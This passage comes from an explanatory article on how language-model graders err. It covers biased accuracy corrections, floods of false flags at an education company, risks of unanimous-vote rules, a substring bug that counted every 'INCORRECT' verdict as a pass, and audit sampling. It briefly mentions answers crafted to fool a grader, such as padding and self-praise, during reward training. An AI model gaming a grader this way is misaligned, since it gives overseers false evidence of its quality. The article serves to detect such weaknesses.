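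Fiedler recommends reporting J separately for each model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models. Comparisons can still be wrong when the difference in J is small. On mathematics questions, the same grader's J was 0.40 for one model and 0.52 for the other, a difference that could have been due to chance. The two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded a tie.

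### Looking for rare failures

A grader that looks for rare mistakes can have a low error rate and still be wrong about most of the answers it flags. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a dangerous mistake, and a grader flags all of these but also flags 1% of the good answers. Out of 100,000 answers, it will flag 100 dangerous ones and 999 good ones, so only about 9% of its flags will be right.

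*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. MagicSchool uses 21 language-model graders, each of which checks the tools' output for one kind of failure, such as a false claim, a mathematical error or a reply that stops halfway. In a test on 2,482 artificial cases, the graders raised 4,002 flags, of which only 24 (0.6%) were correct.

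The researchers then chose the best model for each grader and had most graders judge each case several times, raising a flag only if every verdict was a fail. They also rewrote most of the rubrics to reserve a fail for clear and serious cases. One old rubric had failed any reply with three or more phrases of praise, so it flagged warm replies that also corrected the pupil's work. After the changes, 43 of the 88 flags (49%) were right.

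The improvement is probably real, but the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. People checked all 88 of the later flags, while fixed rules had settled many of the earlier ones. The researchers also tuned the graders on the same cases they used for the final count. Of the 43 correct flags, 30 were for malformed or cut-off replies, which are easy to confirm. Only 13 of the other 58 flags (22%) were right.

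Requiring a unanimous verdict also makes it easier for an error to get through. If a grader notices a subtle error 60% of the time, and its verdicts are independent, five runs will all catch it only 8% of the time. To guard against this, the researchers wrote 570 examples of severe failures and had people confirm them. The final graders caught every one. But the smallest group had only 12 examples, and catching all 12 could happen with a true rate as low as 73.5%. The examples were also meant to be unmistakable, so they don't measure how many plausible errors the graders miss. Rohlfs and colleagues accept the added risk of missed errors because the graders only help staff decide what to improve, and they warn against using the unanimity rule to moderate content in real time.

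A sudden change in the grader can look like a change in what it grades. After a vendor upgraded the model behind MagicSchool's factual-accuracy grader, the share of replies that passed fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The replies had not become worse, but the company had to investigate before it could be sure.

### Faults in the program around the grader

Ordinary code turns a language model's verdict into a score, and a bug in that code can make the score wrong even when the verdict is right. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) studied whether small models drop correct answers when a user objects, using Claude Haiku 4.5 to grade the replies. In the first run, the program reported 190 correct answers, 10 retracted ones and no incorrect ones.

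The program looked for the word "CORRECT" in each verdict before looking for "INCORRECT". Because "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", it counted every "INCORRECT" as a pass. Its false acceptance rate was close to 100%, however good the grading model's verdicts were. The researchers noticed the error because the model being tested was too small to have got everything right, and because they had read replies that were plainly wrong. They changed the program to match whole words and to test for "INCORRECT" first. Because they had saved the models' replies, they could regrade them within minutes without rerunning the experiment.

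Leaving out answers that the program can't process is a less obvious fault. In the benchmark by Lelièvre and colleagues, the code could not read 40 of the multiple-choice answers from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. The model scored 53.6% on the English questions without those answers, but 48.9% when a language model interpreted them, because most of the 40 were wrong. The same step raised the score of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by two points. Leaving out unreadable answers would have made the gap between the two models look smaller.

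### Checks that catch these errors

The most useful check is to have people mark a random sample of the answers the grader is judging, with a separate sample for each model or group of pupils. A researcher who borrows error rates from another test set risks the kind of reversal Fiedler found. At least two people should mark each answer independently, without knowing the grader's verdict, so that the researcher can also measure how often people disagree.

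The sample has to contain enough wrong answers, which is harder to achieve as the model writing the answers improves. Out of 200 answers from a model that is right 90% of the time, only about 20 will be wrong. Even if the grader rejects all 20, its false acceptance rate could be as high as 14%. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%, one would need about 300 wrong answers, all rejected by the grader. Lee and colleagues suggest marking a small pilot sample first, then dividing the remaining marks between correct and wrong answers in the proportion that makes the interval narrowest. For the fire-safety grader, this would mean marking about three or four correct answers for every wrong one. That is efficient for estimating a score, but someone who wants to use the grader for training should mark more wrong answers than correct ones, because false acceptances matter most there.

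A random sample may contain no answers written to fool the grader and few convincing wrong ones. Each kind needs its own test, with results reported separately, because a combined average would hide the fact that a grader rejects every trick but accepts every misconception. One test set might include near-empty answers, padded answers and answers containing self-praise. Another might include errors that experts have found in the work of the strongest writer available, or common misconceptions, such as the claim that Earth's tilt causes summer by bringing a hemisphere closer to the Sun.

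Error rates also need measuring again whenever the writer or the grader changes. A fixed set of human-marked answers will reveal a change in the grader, such as the upgrade at MagicSchool, because the answers stay the same. If the writer has started making subtler errors, the fixed set can't show it, so people have to mark new answers from that writer. When a grader supplies rewards, this should happen several times during training, since the model is changing throughout.

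Audits must include answers that the grader accepted. MagicSchool's staff review the flags, and Texas districts resubmit scores that seem too low, so neither process is likely to find an answer that got more credit than it deserved.
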